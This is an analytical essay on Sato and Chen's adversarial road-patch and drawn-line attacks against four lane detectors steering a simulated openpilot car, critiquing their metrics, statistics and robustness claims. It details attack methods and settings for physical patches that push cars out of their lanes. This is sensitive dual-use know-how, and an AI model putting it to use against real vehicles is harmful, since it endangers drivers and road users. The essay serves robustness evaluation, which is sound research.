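For SCNN and LaneATT, the score falls when any lane line disappears. An attack to the left can therefore lower the score by erasing lines on either side, and an attack to the right can raise it by adding false lines anywhere. The published success rates combine the two directions, so readers can't tell whether this asymmetry affected the results.

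The white-box attack on PolyLaneNet is less able to use shortcuts such as making a line disappear. The attack's formula does not include PolyLaneNet's confidence values, and the software drops a line abruptly when its confidence falls below 0.5. This abrupt step gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, so it can only try to move the lines. A search that compares finished scores could still find a pattern that makes a line disappear.

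A misleading score cannot create a false success, because the simulation measures success by how far the car moves. But such a score can misdirect the attack. If the patch erases lines without changing the car's path, the detector looks more robust than it is. A missing line can also steer the car. Sato and Chen note that if a detector misses the left line of the ego lane, the software may use the left line of the neighbouring lane instead, and the car drifts left. By the same reasoning, an attack to the left that erases the right line might send the car right, which would count only in the untargeted rate. It is hard to say which of these effects would be larger.

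The code may not follow the published formula exactly. Sato and Chen state that a centred road scores 0.5, but SCNN learned to mark lane lines as stripes 16 pixels wide. A clearly visible line therefore adds a total probability of about 16 to each row, which makes the formula's score many times too high. To get 0.5, the code would have to divide each row by its total, which would also remove most of the gain from erasing a line. Sato and Chen have released the code for their 2022 study, and it may well contain such a step, so the loophole in the formulas may not have affected the experiments.

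Another mismatch, which affects all four detectors, is that the score counts every lane line while the controller uses only the two lines of the ego lane. With four lines in columns 1, 3, 7 and 9, the score is 5. Moving either the outer two or the inner two one column to the right raises it to 5.5, but only moving the inner two steers the car. The effect of this mismatch is probably limited, since the patch covers the ego lane and at most a narrow strip on either side.

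The score also measures position, whereas the "lane bending" goal rewarded a change of direction. An attack can therefore raise the score by shifting the lines without turning them, which moves the car only slightly to the side.

Other researchers have chosen goals that suit a single output format. Blazevic, Toch and Basic (2024), in *Highway Hijackers*, attacked only segmentation networks, SCNN among them. They drew a target map with the lane lines far to the left and computed a patch that made the network's output match it as closely as possible. An erased line would not match the target, so this method tends not to erase lines. A polynomial has no equivalent map. *Lane Detection Overview*, a page on backdoor attacks, describes choosing a separate goal for each type of model. That may produce stronger attacks, but one detector might then do worse than another only because the goal chosen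 for it was more effective. Sato and Chen's shared goal reduces this problem, but the resulting attack may not be the strongest possible against any of the four.

### The three attacks

Sato and Chen ran each attack for 200 iterations, but an iteration involves very different amounts of work.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | What the attack adjusts | Work in 200 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
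| White-box patch | The network's weights | Grey levels across the patch | 200 updates with exact gradients |
| Black-box patch | The network's outputs | Grey levels across the patch | 20,000 trial patterns |
| Drawn line | The network's outputs | Two end points and a width | 200 trial lines |

The white-box patch uses the original code for the dirty road patch but replaces lane bending with the new score. It keeps the settings that Sato and colleagues found best balanced effect and concealment. The pattern may alter half of the patch's area, the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) is 0.01, and the penalty for visible changes has a weight λ of 0.001.

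The same λ may restrain the patch less for some detectors than for others. The optimiser balances the penalty against the score, so if one detector's score is on a scale 16 times larger, the penalty counts for a sixteenth as much. The patch for that detector could be more conspicuous and perhaps more effective. Whether this happened depends on how the code scales the scores. The limits on colour and altered area apply to every patch either way.

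The black-box patch uses the same settings but estimates its gradients with natural evolution strategies (NES). In each iteration, NES separately adds 100 random noise patterns to the current pattern and measures the score of each result. It then averages the noise patterns, giving more weight to those that scored well, and adjusts the pattern in the direction of that average.

A hundred trials give only a rough estimate of the gradient for a large pattern. If the patch had 10,000 adjustable points and the score changed in proportion to each of them, the estimated direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Many such steps can still make progress, but more slowly than exact ones. Sato and Chen suspect that the limits on the pattern, such as its grey colours, make the estimate even harder to use. They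 tried 400 iterations against PolyLaneNet and found only one more success in 40 scenarios, so they conclude that the attack had mostly levelled off.

Five numbers define the drawn line: two coordinates for each end point, and the width. The end points can lie anywhere in the area that a patch would cover, and the width can range from 1.2 cm to 12 cm, which includes the usual 10 cm of a real marking. The search method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts the lines it has tried into better and worse groups, then proposes new lines that resemble the better ones. Two hundred trials may be enough to find a good line, though Sato and Chen do not report a longer search.

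Both black-box attacks require more access than the name may suggest. The score for SCNN uses a probability for every pixel, and the score for LaneATT uses the probability and offsets of every candidate. An attacker who could only watch where a car drives would not have these numbers.

The three attacks appear together only in the 2021 study and its workshop version. The 2022 study used only the white-box patch, so its results cannot confirm or correct the earlier ones for drawn lines.

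### From detected lines to a moving car

The 2021 simulation uses 20 highway drives from comma2k19, a public collection of recorded driving. Sato and Chen chose drives in which the road ahead was clear for at least 5 to 9 seconds. They attacked each drive once to the left and once to the right, which gave 40 scenarios per detector and attack, so each scenario accounts for 2.5 percentage points of any success rate.

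All four detectors were trained on TuSimple images, which came from a different camera, so Sato and Chen cropped the comma2k19 frames to look similar. According to the supplement to the 2022 study, they removed the car's bonnet and part of the sky, leaving 140 rows of sky above 580 rows of ground. They also trimmed the sides until the lane took up 78% of the picture's width.

As in the optimisation of the dirty road patch, each simulated step turns the detected lines into a steering angle, moves the car and redraws the next recorded frame from the car's new position. The four detectors place their lines in the driver's view, so the software first converts them to a view from above. openpilot's controller then steers midway between the left and right lines.

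The conversion depends on the camera's height and the road's tilt. Sato and Chen set it by hand for each scenario, using the lane markings, and adjusted it until the car could drive straight in a straight lane. Redrawing the frames distorts the sides somewhat, but the cropping removes most of the distortion.

The controller uses model predictive control. It uses the car's speed and current steering angle to calculate which series of steering angles would best follow the path over the next stretch of road, applies the start of that series and then recalculates. The speed always comes from the recording, so the simulated car does not brake or accelerate in response to an attack.

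The motion model is a kinematic bicycle model, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel and assumes that the tyres never slip. If v is the speed, ψ the angle between the car and the lane, δ the angle of the front wheels and B the distance between the axles, then in the simplest version:

sideways speed = v · sin ψ

turning rate = (v / B) · tan δ

For the Toyota RAV4, B is 2.65 m. If the front wheels stay half a degree off centre at 45 mph, the car turns by about 3.8° per second. It drifts 0.67 m in the first second and passes the 0.735 m threshold almost immediately afterwards, so the attack needs only a slight but sustained steering error. The model leaves out the car's mass, tyre stiffness and air resistance. Sato and Chen consider it accurate enough to compare detectors, which seems reasonable because the model is the same for all four detectors.

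In 2021 the optimiser generated the patch's pattern from the first 20 frames, or one second, but the test lasted 50 frames. At 45 mph the car covers 20 m in one second and reaches the far end of the patch, 43 m from its starting point, after about 2.1 seconds. For more than half of the drive across the patch, the pattern had to work from positions that the optimiser had not used. A detector could withstand an attack in this test partly because the pattern did not work in the later frames.

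Sato and Chen changed several of these settings in 2022:

| | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios per detector and attack | 40, from 20 drives | 100, from 100 clips |
| Direction | Left and right on every drive | Left on 50 clips, right on the other 50 |
| Patch size | 5.4 m × 36 m | 3.6 m × 36 m |
| Frames in the driving test | 50 | 20 |
| openpilot version for steering | 0.7.0 | 0.6.6 |
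| Main measure | Success rate at 0.735 m | E2E-LD in metres |

The test was shortened to one second because the original patch had taken about that long, on average, to succeed against openpilot. The code for that patch, ASGuard-UCI's *DRP-attack*, also uses openpilot 0.6.6. The 2022 study covers more roads but uses the same general method and four detectors, so the two studies are not independent tests.

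### What the detectors shared and where they differed

Within each study, all four detectors were tested on the same roads at the same recorded speeds, with the same controller and the same model of the car. The patches had the same size, starting distance and limits on their appearance. The detectors were also trained on the same TuSimple images, and none used information from earlier frames. Differences in their results are therefore unlikely to come from the road or the controller.

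The four networks differed in much more than their output format, because Sato and Chen used pretrained weights instead of building four versions of one network that differed only in the last part.

| | SCNN | UltraFast | LaneATT | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone that Sato and Chen list | None given | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | EfficientNet-b0 |
| Source of the weights | A separate PyTorch version | The detector's authors | The detector's authors | The detector's authors |
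| TuSimple accuracy they list | 96.53% | 95.87% | 95.63% | 88.62% |

ResNet is a widely used family of backbones, and the number in each name is the number of layers. LaneATT's backbone is therefore deeper than UltraFast's, while PolyLaneNet's belongs to a different family. The detectors also differed in size, in how their developers had trained them, including which errors training penalised, and in accuracy on clean images. PolyLaneNet's accuracy figure comes from validation images, however, and may not be strictly comparable with the rest.

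Each network also rescales the cropped picture to its own input size, so the same patch on the road reaches the networks at different resolutions. Fine detail that survives in one may blur away in another. The white-box attack can adapt its pattern to each resolution, but it can use more detail against some networks than others.

Training the detectors on the same images may still not have made the comparison fair. Sato and Chen note that TuSimple images are generally brighter and have more contrast than those in comma2k19, and suggest that LaneATT may have adapted too closely to the TuSimple images. To check the effect of changing datasets, they later trained all four detectors for another 10 epochs (passes through the training data) on 100 other comma2k19 scenarios, using openpilot's lane detections as labels. They then repeated the 2022 attacks on the retrained networks.

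## The view that the most accurate detectors are the most robust

Researchers usually compare lane detectors by their scores on a public benchmark. In *A Comparative Study of Multi-Model Lane Detection Methods*, for example, Zou tested SCNN, LaneATT and a third detector with the standard CULane evaluation. Sato and Chen chose UltraFast, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT for their 2021 study because each had the highest accuracy among detectors of its type with official code. Anyone who picks a detector for a car by its score is assuming something close to the view that the most accurate detector is also the hardest to mislead, though few people argue this outright.

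The assumption seems reasonable at first, because a detector scores well by finding lane lines despite shadows, worn paint or traffic, and a patch might be just one more difficulty. Sato and Chen object that robustness and performance usually trade off. A detector can also overfit to one dataset, so that its score there overstates how well it works on other images.

### How the benchmark scores a line

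TuSimple accuracy compares a detected line with one that a person has marked, in a fixed set of image rows. A row is right if the two positions lie within 20 pixels of each other. Accuracy is the share of rows that are right:

accuracy = (1/|H|) · Σ<sub>i∈H</sub> tp<sub>i</sub>

H is the set of rows, and tp<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the detector's output for row i is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a row without a line, such as one in the sky, the output is right if the detector leaves the row empty.

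The F1 score is calculated from whole lines, and a detected line is correct if at least 85% of its rows are right. Precision is the share of detected lines that are correct, recall is the share of real lines that the detector found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a line has 56 rows, at least 48 (85.7%) must be right for it to count as correct. With only 47 right (83.9%), it counts as a false detection, and the real line counts as missed.

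### Scores under attack

Sato and Chen took 30 random clips from the TuSimple test set and attacked each one to the left and to the right, for a total of 60 scenarios. The patch was 3.6 m wide, compared with 5.4 m in the same study's driving simulations. They scored only the two lines of the ego lane in each clip's one labeled frame, and no controller steered a car.

| Detector (accuracy / F1) | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
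|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% / 88% | 51% / 29% | 87% / 77% | 78% / 63% |
| SCNN | 89% / 75% | 58% / 28% | 86% / 69% | 72% / 37% |
| UltraFast | 87% / 77% | 36% / 8% | 83% / 72% | 58% / 35% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% / 50% | 53% / 19% | 65% / 42% | 68% / 43% |

PolyLaneNet's accuracy without an attack is 72%, far below the 93.36% that Tabelini and colleagues measured on the full test set. The detectors generally scored below their published figures, which Sato and Chen take as a sign that ego-lane lines are harder to detect than other lines. One possible reason is that the lines of neighbouring lanes leave the image at the side, so they are absent from many image rows, and those rows are easy to get right.

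The view holds best for the black-box patch, which is the weakest attack. It barely changes most of the scores, and the detectors rank in the same order as they do without an attack. Under the drawn line, UltraFast falls from third place to last. Under the white-box patch, LaneATT drops from first to third and PolyLaneNet rises from last to second.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Sato and Chen give no margins of error, but if accuracy varied by about 30 points from one scenario to the next, an average over 60 scenarios would be uncertain by about 4 points. That would put the order of SCNN, PolyLaneNet and LaneATT under the white-box patch in doubt, though probably not UltraFast's last place.

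Robustness could also mean how little a detector's score changes, and on that definition the ranking looks different again.

| Points of accuracy lost | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| SCNN | 31 | 3 | 17 |
| LaneATT | 43 | 7 | 16 |
| UltraFast | 51 | 4 | 29 |

PolyLaneNet, the least accurate detector, loses the least accuracy under the two stronger attacks. But a detector that starts at 72% has less accuracy to lose than one that starts at 94%. Measured as a share of starting accuracy, the white-box losses keep the same order, from 26% for PolyLaneNet to 59% for UltraFast. Measured by F1, PolyLaneNet has almost no advantage over SCNN, since the patch removes 62% of PolyLaneNet's score and 63% of SCNN's.

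The retrained detectors from the 2022 study allow a better check because their scores without an attack were nearly equal. After retraining on other comma2k19 clips, all four scored 92% or 93% on the 100 comma2k19 test clips without an attack. Under the white-box patch, Sato and Chen measured 67% for SCNN, 62% for PolyLaneNet, 51% for LaneATT and 49% for UltraFast. This 18-point spread is hard to reconcile with the view that accuracy predicts robustness. Before retraining, PolyLaneNet had scored 78% without an attack and 59% under the patch, again losing 19 points, the smallest loss of the four. Its loss grew to 31 points after retraining, so its low starting score probably explains part of its earlier advantage.

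The view has better support when the disturbances are not optimised. In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained five detectors on 40,000 simulated images and tested them with shadows, reflections, traffic and damaged or repaired road surfaces. The detectors ranked in the same order of accuracy with and without these disturbances. GANet, which finds key points and groups them into lines, was the most accurate, but its accuracy also fell the most, from 88.1% to 80.6%. SCNN was the least accurate, and its accuracy fell the least, from 69.4% to 65.3%. Deeper backbones tended to improve both accuracy and robustness.

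Those results may not carry over to patches. When Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images to help it resist attacks, accuracy on their disturbances fell by 1.45 points. They conclude that the disturbances differ from adversarial noise. A good benchmark score may therefore be some evidence that a detector can handle shadows, but very little evidence that it can handle patches.

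### Errors that the score misjudges

A tolerance of 20 pixels covers a greater width of road further from the car. With the example camera used earlier for the half-metre shift, it is 10 cm at 5 m and 50 cm at 25 m. A small sideways error close to the car can therefore count as wrong while a larger one further away counts as correct.

Suppose a detector places both lines of the ego lane 40 cm too far to the right, parallel to the real ones. The car settles 40 cm off centre and stays in its lane. But the error is larger than 20 pixels in every row from pixel row 320 to the bottom of the image, so only 16 of the 56 rows are correct, and eight of those are above the horizon. The detector's accuracy is 29% and its F1 score is zero.

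Suppose both lines are 19 pixels too far to the right in every row. Accuracy is 100%, but on the road these lines veer to the right by nearly 2 cm per metre, and a car that follows them starts to drift. If the error were 25 pixels, every row containing a line would count as wrong.

F1 also allows eight of the 56 rows to be wrong by any amount. If they are the eight lowest rows, the line can bend sharply just in front of the car and still pass, although with this camera those rows cover only about half a metre of road. If they are the eight rows just below the horizon, the line can be wrong everywhere beyond about 18 m, a distance the car covers in less than a second at 45 mph.

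Tabelini and colleagues say the TuSimple metric is too permissive about local errors. To test this, they fitted straight lines to the marked lanes in the test images. The best straight lines reached an accuracy of 96.22%, which is higher than LaneATT's published 95.63% and only slightly below SCNN's 96.53%. A detector that outputs only straight lines could therefore, in principle, score near the top of the benchmark.

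In one clip attacked to the left, SCNN scored slightly higher than PolyLaneNet (79% against 76%), but Sato and Chen describe SCNN's lines as heavily curved by the attack, while PolyLaneNet's ran roughly parallel to the real ones. When the detectors steered a simulated car, LaneATT, the most accurate of the four without an attack, was the easiest to push out of its lane.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) write in *LSM* that lane detection still lacks sufficient safety metrics. Their metric combines the detection range, the sideways error and the danger of the situation, such as a detected lane that extends into oncoming traffic. *EPSM* (2025) adapts it by averaging the sideways error along the line. Measuring that error on the road avoids the uneven pixel tolerance, but a parallel line and one that veers away can have the same average error.

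### A correlation with the wrong sign

In their 2022 study, Sato and Chen make the stronger claim that some recent gains in benchmark scores may have made driving worse. For each detector, they correlated accuracy and F1 with E2E-LD, the car's largest distance from the lane centre, on the same 100 comma2k19 clips. Without an attack, the correlation coefficients ranged from −0.57 to −0.65 for accuracy and from −0.55 to −0.60 for F1, and all eight were statistically significant. Sato and Chen interpret the negative sign as a conflict between benchmark scores and good driving.

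A lower E2E-LD is better, so a negative correlation with accuracy means the car strayed less on clips where the detector was more accurate. At first glance, the figures support the benchmark.

The claim could still be right if Sato and Chen had reversed the sign of E2E-LD before calculating the correlations, but their other correlations make that unlikely. They also tested the average distance between detected and real lines, seen from above, and their own measure, per-frame simulated lateral deviation (PSLD). PSLD is the largest deviation when the detector steers a simulated car for one frame and the car then follows the true lane centre for several more. The table shows the results averaged over the four detectors.

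| Measure | A high value means | Average r with E2E-LD, no attack | Average r with E2E-LD, white-box patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good detection | −0.60 | −0.14 |
| F1 | Good detection | −0.58 | −0.14 |
| Distance between lines (L1) | Poor detection | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PSLD | Large deviation | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Larger distance errors go with larger E2E-LD, as expected if E2E-LD has its ordinary sign. Accuracy would conflict with good driving only if that sign were reversed for accuracy and F1 alone. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes such a reversal. The project page and the description of the released code repeat the claim of a conflict without giving a sign convention.

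The paper describes UltraFast's deviation of 0.18 m, the smallest of the four without an attack, as the "highest E2E-LD", as though a higher E2E-LD were better. The most likely explanation for the confusion is that Sato and Chen misread the sign. If so, accuracy tracked the car's deviation on clean roads about as well as PSLD did, and slightly better for every detector except SCNN.

The same misreading would have undermined their search for better thresholds. They varied the pixel tolerance from 5 to 50 and the share of rows that must be right for a line to count as correct from 50% to 90%, looking for the highest correlation between F1 and E2E-LD. Because a negative correlation means the two metrics agree here, the highest value marks the setting where they agree least. For the clean clips, the paper's table lists 5 pixels and 90% as the best setting, where the correlations for F1 shrink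 to between −0.24 and 0.10.

Even with the sign corrected, the correlations give little support to the view that the most accurate detector is the most robust. Each correlation is across clips for a single detector, so it shows which roads that detector does well on, not which of two detectors is better. The differences between detectors on clean roads don't support the view either, since average deviations ranged only from 18 to 21 cm while accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%.

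Under the white-box patch, most of the relationship disappears. Only three of the eight correlations for accuracy and F1 are significant, and they lie between −0.24 and −0.28, so the score explains at most 8% of the variation in how far the car strays. After retraining, none of the eight is significant. PSLD has a much stronger correlation under attack, at 0.95, but part of this probably comes from how it is calculated, because in each frame it starts from the position to which the attack has already moved the car.

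## The view that curve regressors are the most robust

The detectors rank quite differently when they steer a car than they do on the benchmark. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate of the four on TuSimple, was the hardest to push out of its lane in the 2021 simulations and again in 2022. Sato and Chen call it the most robust of the four, which suggests that curve regressors may be harder to mislead than other detectors. The simulations are more relevant than any benchmark score because they measure where the car goes. But they include only one curve regressor, so extending the result to the whole type requires an argument about how curves behave.

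### Forty scenarios with the detector steering

The table shows how often each attack pushed the car past the 0.735 m threshold in the 40 scenarios of 2021, along with the benign failure rates.

| Detector (targeted / untargeted success) | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line | Benign failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 78% / 98% | 53% / 88% | 90% / 95% | 20% |
| SCNN | 78% / 98% | 43% / 75% | 58% / 70% | 30% |
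| UltraFast | 75% / 90% | 50% / 48% or 93% | 83% / 93% | 25% |
| PolyLaneNet | 48% / 78% | 25% / 43% | 30% / 48% | 5% |

Sato and Chen report two untargeted rates for the black-box patch on UltraFast, 48% in their results table and 93% in a chart of the same experiments. The 48% must be wrong, since an untargeted rate cannot be lower than the targeted one. The true rate is at least 50%, which is still above PolyLaneNet's 43%.

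PolyLaneNet has the lowest attack success rate in every column. The gap is widest for the drawn line, which worked as intended in 12 of 40 scenarios against PolyLaneNet and in 36 against LaneATT. The drawn line also succeeded in 33 scenarios against UltraFast, even though UltraFast lacks the preset straight lines that had made LaneATT seem potentially vulnerable to this attack.

The published example images fit these figures. In one scenario, 0.2 seconds after the start, the attacks had greatly changed the lines detected by every network except PolyLaneNet. In frames from attacks to the left, LaneATT steered the car out of its lane under the white-box patch and the drawn line, while PolyLaneNet kept it in the lane under all three attacks. These are selected examples, so they illustrate the result but add little evidence for it.

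Even with PolyLaneNet, the most robust detector, the car left its course in 31 of 40 scenarios under the white-box patch, 19 times to the side the attacker intended and 12 times to the other. Those 12 are 39% of its departures, compared with 17% to 21% for the other three detectors. PolyLaneNet's advantage in the targeted rate therefore comes partly from the attacker having less control over the car's direction, even when the patch disturbs the steering. This matters to an attacker who wants to push a car into oncoming traffic, but the driver may hit something on either side.

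The drawn-line figure may also overstate PolyLaneNet's robustness. A line computed against LaneATT pushed a car using PolyLaneNet off course in 90% of scenarios, compared with 48% for a line computed against PolyLaneNet itself.

### How much of the lead could be chance

Forty scenarios are not many. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. One standard formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, is:

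[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of scenarios and z is 1.96. The formula gives the following intervals for the targeted rates.

| Targeted successes out of 40 (95% interval) | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 31 (63–88%) | 21 (37–67%) | 36 (77–96%) |
| SCNN | 31 (63–88%) | 17 (29–58%) | 23 (42–71%) |
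| UltraFast | 30 (60–86%) | 20 (35–65%) | 33 (68–91%) |
| PolyLaneNet | 19 (33–63%) | 10 (14–40%) | 12 (18–45%) |

Under the white-box patch, PolyLaneNet's interval ends at about 62.5%, almost exactly where the intervals for LaneATT and SCNN begin. If two detectors were equally vulnerable, a gap as large as 19 against 31 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. PolyLaneNet's lead over LaneATT and UltraFast is even larger under the drawn line. Its leads over SCNN under the black-box patch (10 against 17) and over UltraFast in the untargeted white-box rate (31 against 36) could well be due to chance.

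These intervals treat the 40 scenarios as independent, although they come in pairs from 20 drives. If the two attacks on a drive always had the same outcome, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the white-box intervals would widen to 28–68% for PolyLaneNet and 56–90% for LaneATT and SCNN, with considerable overlap between the two ranges. But if a detector tends to drift right on a particular road, the attack to the right may succeed there and the attack to the left fail, which would make the 40 scenarios slightly more informative than 40 independent ones. The published totals do not show which is the case. A drive-by-drive comparison would be more sensitive than these intervals, because all four detectors were tested on the same roads.

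The benign failure rates are less certain. Without an attack, the left and right versions of a drive are identical, so these rates probably come from only 20 runs per detector. PolyLaneNet's 5% would then be one failure, against four for LaneATT, five for UltraFast and six for SCNN. Even the gap between one and six would arise by chance about 9% of the time. PolyLaneNet may well have performed best on clean roads, but these runs are weak evidence of it.

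### The second test, before and after retraining

In the 2022 study, Sato and Chen used 100 clips and a narrower patch, and measured how far the car strayed from the lane centre (E2E-LD). The table also includes their results from repeating the test with the retrained detectors.

| E2E-LD in metres | Original, no attack | Original, white-box patch | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, white-box patch |
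|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| SCNN | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| UltraFast | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| LaneATT | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

With the original weights, PolyLaneNet ranks first again. The four detectors kept the car about equally well centred on clean roads, so their differences under attack do not just reflect poor driving. The patch added 0.18 m to PolyLaneNet's deviation, 0.27 m to SCNN's, 0.40 m to UltraFast's and 0.51 m to LaneATT's. LaneATT's average deviation of 0.72 m after one second is close to the first study's 0.735 m threshold. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the original PolyLaneNet was harder to steer off course than the original LaneATT.

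PolyLaneNet's advantage over SCNN is less clear. Sato and Chen do not report how much the deviations varied between clips. If the standard deviation was about 0.3 m, the difference between two detectors would be uncertain by about 8 cm in either direction. PolyLaneNet's 10 cm lead over SCNN would then be barely large enough to rule out chance, while its leads of 20 cm and 34 cm over the other two detectors would be well above the uncertainty.

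Retraining removed PolyLaneNet's lead over SCNN. Its deviation under attack rose by 16 cm to 0.54 m, slightly more than SCNN's 0.52 m. Sato and Chen still describe PolyLaneNet as the most robust detector in this test. It does better than SCNN on their per-frame measure, PSLD (0.55 m against 0.61 m), but not on E2E-LD, which they define as the measure that matters for driving. The two are probably best considered tied, with both still ahead of UltraFast and LaneATT.

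PolyLaneNet's results weaken the case that curve regressors are inherently more robust. The model output the same kind of cubic before and after retraining, but its deviation under attack grew by more than 40%. Its earlier robustness therefore depended at least partly on its weights.

### The argument from rigidity

A general claim about curve regressors needs a reason why a curve should protect the car. The most promising reason is that a curve is rigid. Sato and Chen do not set this out as a formal argument, but their 2021 study contains most of the pieces:

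1. A cubic cannot kink, so a patch cannot displace a short stretch of a PolyLaneNet line and leave the rest in place.
2. A lane-centring car stays in its lane as long as the detected lines run roughly parallel to the real ones, even if they are some distance away.
3. A local disturbance that would bend another detector's line can therefore only move PolyLaneNet's line as a whole, which steers the car less.

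Sato and Chen argue for the second premise themselves, and the roughly parallel lines that PolyLaneNet produced under attack fit the argument.

The first premise is true by definition, but the error it rules out may do little harm. Suppose a detected line has a 2 m kink at one spot on the road. At 45 mph the car passes that spot in a tenth of a second, enough time for two steering decisions, and the limit on steering changes keeps the car from following the kink. A kink is more dangerous if it appears at the same distance ahead in every frame, because it then affects every path the controller plans.

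SCNN's results are also evidence against the argument from rigidity. It came second in the 2022 study and level with PolyLaneNet after retraining, although its output is the least rigid of the four and so, on that argument, should be the easiest to mislead. Sato and Chen suggest that SCNN did comparatively well because its attacked lines remained parallel to the real lane in most sections and were "not smoothly curved". If so, an error confined to a few sections may steer the car less than a smooth bend along the whole line. This is nearly the opposite of the argument from rigidity, since a cubic produces only smooth bends.

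The second premise is true only if "parallel" means parallel to the road. If a patch tilts both detected lines by the same angle, they stay parallel to each other, but the car follows them out of its lane.

The third step is the weakest, because a line that moves as a whole does not necessarily stay parallel to the road. The effect of an error depends on which of PolyLaneNet's four coefficients is wrong, from the constant a<sub>0</sub> to the y³ coefficient a<sub>3</sub>. The table uses the same example camera as before, and each row changes one coefficient by enough to move the line 0.25 m sideways at a distance of 5 m.

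| Coefficient that changes | Shift at 5 m | Shift at 10 m | Shift at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a<sub>0</sub> | 0.25 m | 0.50 m | 1.25 m |
| a<sub>1</sub> | 0.25 m | 0.36 m | 0.69 m |
| a<sub>2</sub> | 0.25 m | 0.26 m | 0.39 m |
| a<sub>3</sub> | 0.25 m | 0.19 m | 0.21 m |

An error in a<sub>3</sub> shifts this stretch of the line almost in parallel, so the car moves over a little and stays there. An error in a<sub>0</sub> that is the same size at 5 m makes the line veer away, and the car follows it. A patch will usually change several coefficients at once. Some combinations of errors partly cancel out while others add up, and rigidity does not determine which combination a patch produces.

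Researchers who design lane detectors also see a weakness here. *GFSR* (2026) warns in its review of earlier work that slight errors in a curve regressor's parameters can grow along the curve until the line is far from where it should be. *Real-Time Lane Detection via Efficient Feature Alignment and Covariance Optimization* (2026) says the high-order coefficients cause instability that can distort a lane unpredictably. Both papers discuss ordinary detection errors in only a sentence or two, and neither tests any attacks. In the example above, however, a<sub>3</sub> is the least harmful coefficient to get wrong, although that might change on a curved road or with another camera.

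The argument would work for curves fitted to points. If software fits a cubic to 50 points and a patch displaces five of them by 1 m, the fitted line moves by only 10 cm on average, because the other 45 points have not moved. PolyLaneNet has no such points, so the clean part of the road limits the line's shift only if the network has learned to use it that way. For PolyLaneNet, the argument must also assume that a patch on part of the road changes the coefficients only slightly. This assumption has to be tested on each network, and the retraining result suggests that it can be truer of one set of weights than of another.

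Rigidity therefore seems to explain well what PolyLaneNet's errors look like, but not why they were small. The tests also took place mostly on straight highways, which suit PolyLaneNet's bias towards straight lines.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

PolyLaneNet scores worst on the benchmark and resists attacks best, which Sato and Chen call a "typical trade-off of accuracy and robustness" in the workshop version of their study. If they are right, a developer who improves a curve regressor's accuracy should expect to lose some of its robustness.

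Results for the original detectors do not show that PolyLaneNet's robustness comes with worse driving. Without an attack, it had the fewest failures in 2021, and its deviation in 2022 was within 2 cm of the others. Its benchmark accuracy was lower, but the TuSimple score can penalise a line that would keep a car safely in its lane.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also depends entirely on PolyLaneNet. Among the other three detectors, those with higher published accuracy deviated less under attack. SCNN (96.53%) deviated least, followed by UltraFast (95.87%) and LaneATT (95.63%). Their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, so this isn't evidence that accuracy makes a detector robust. But one detector out of four isn't much evidence of a trade-off either.

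Retraining is a better test because it compares each detector with itself. Sato and Chen conclude that the extra training improved driving on clean roads and harmed robustness. PolyLaneNet fits that description. Its deviation fell from 0.20 m to 0.13 m without an attack and rose from 0.38 m to 0.54 m with one. LaneATT improved by the same 7 cm on clean roads, but its deviation under attack hardly changed. SCNN and UltraFast each deviated 4 cm more under attack and barely improved on clean roads. PolyLaneNet may have a trade-off between clean-road driving and robustness, but the other detectors' results provide little evidence of a general rule.

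### Newer curve regressors

PolyLaneNet dates from 2020, and later curve regressors use different curves and training methods. If curve regressors as a whole are robust, these later ones should do well too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It extends the *LanEvil* tests, which use shadows, road damage and other disturbances, to seven detectors, including BézierLaneNet. All except SCNN use the same backbone, which makes the comparison more even in that respect than Sato and Chen's.

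| Percentage points lost | Accuracy, all disturbances | F1, all disturbances | Accuracy, shadows | Accuracy, road damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 4.1 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| UltraFast | 4.4 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| CLRNet | 4.7 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| LaneFormer | 5.3 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| LaneATT | 5.3 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| BézierLaneNet | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| GANet | 7.5 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 4.0 |

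BézierLaneNet lost the second most accuracy but the second least F1, so its rank depends on the metric. It was about average on road damage, the category most like a dirty road patch, which includes cracks, repairs and tyre marks. Shadows hurt it almost as much as they hurt GANet, the worst of the seven. Many of these shadows came from fences, rails and wires and resembled lane markings, so it is doubtful that a curve's rigidity protects the detector from misleading local patterns.

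This is still only weak evidence against the view. Nobody computed the shadows to mislead a particular network, and these seven detectors did not steer a car. The accuracy score can penalize lines that are parallel to the real ones, so BézierLaneNet could lose a lot of accuracy and still drive acceptably.

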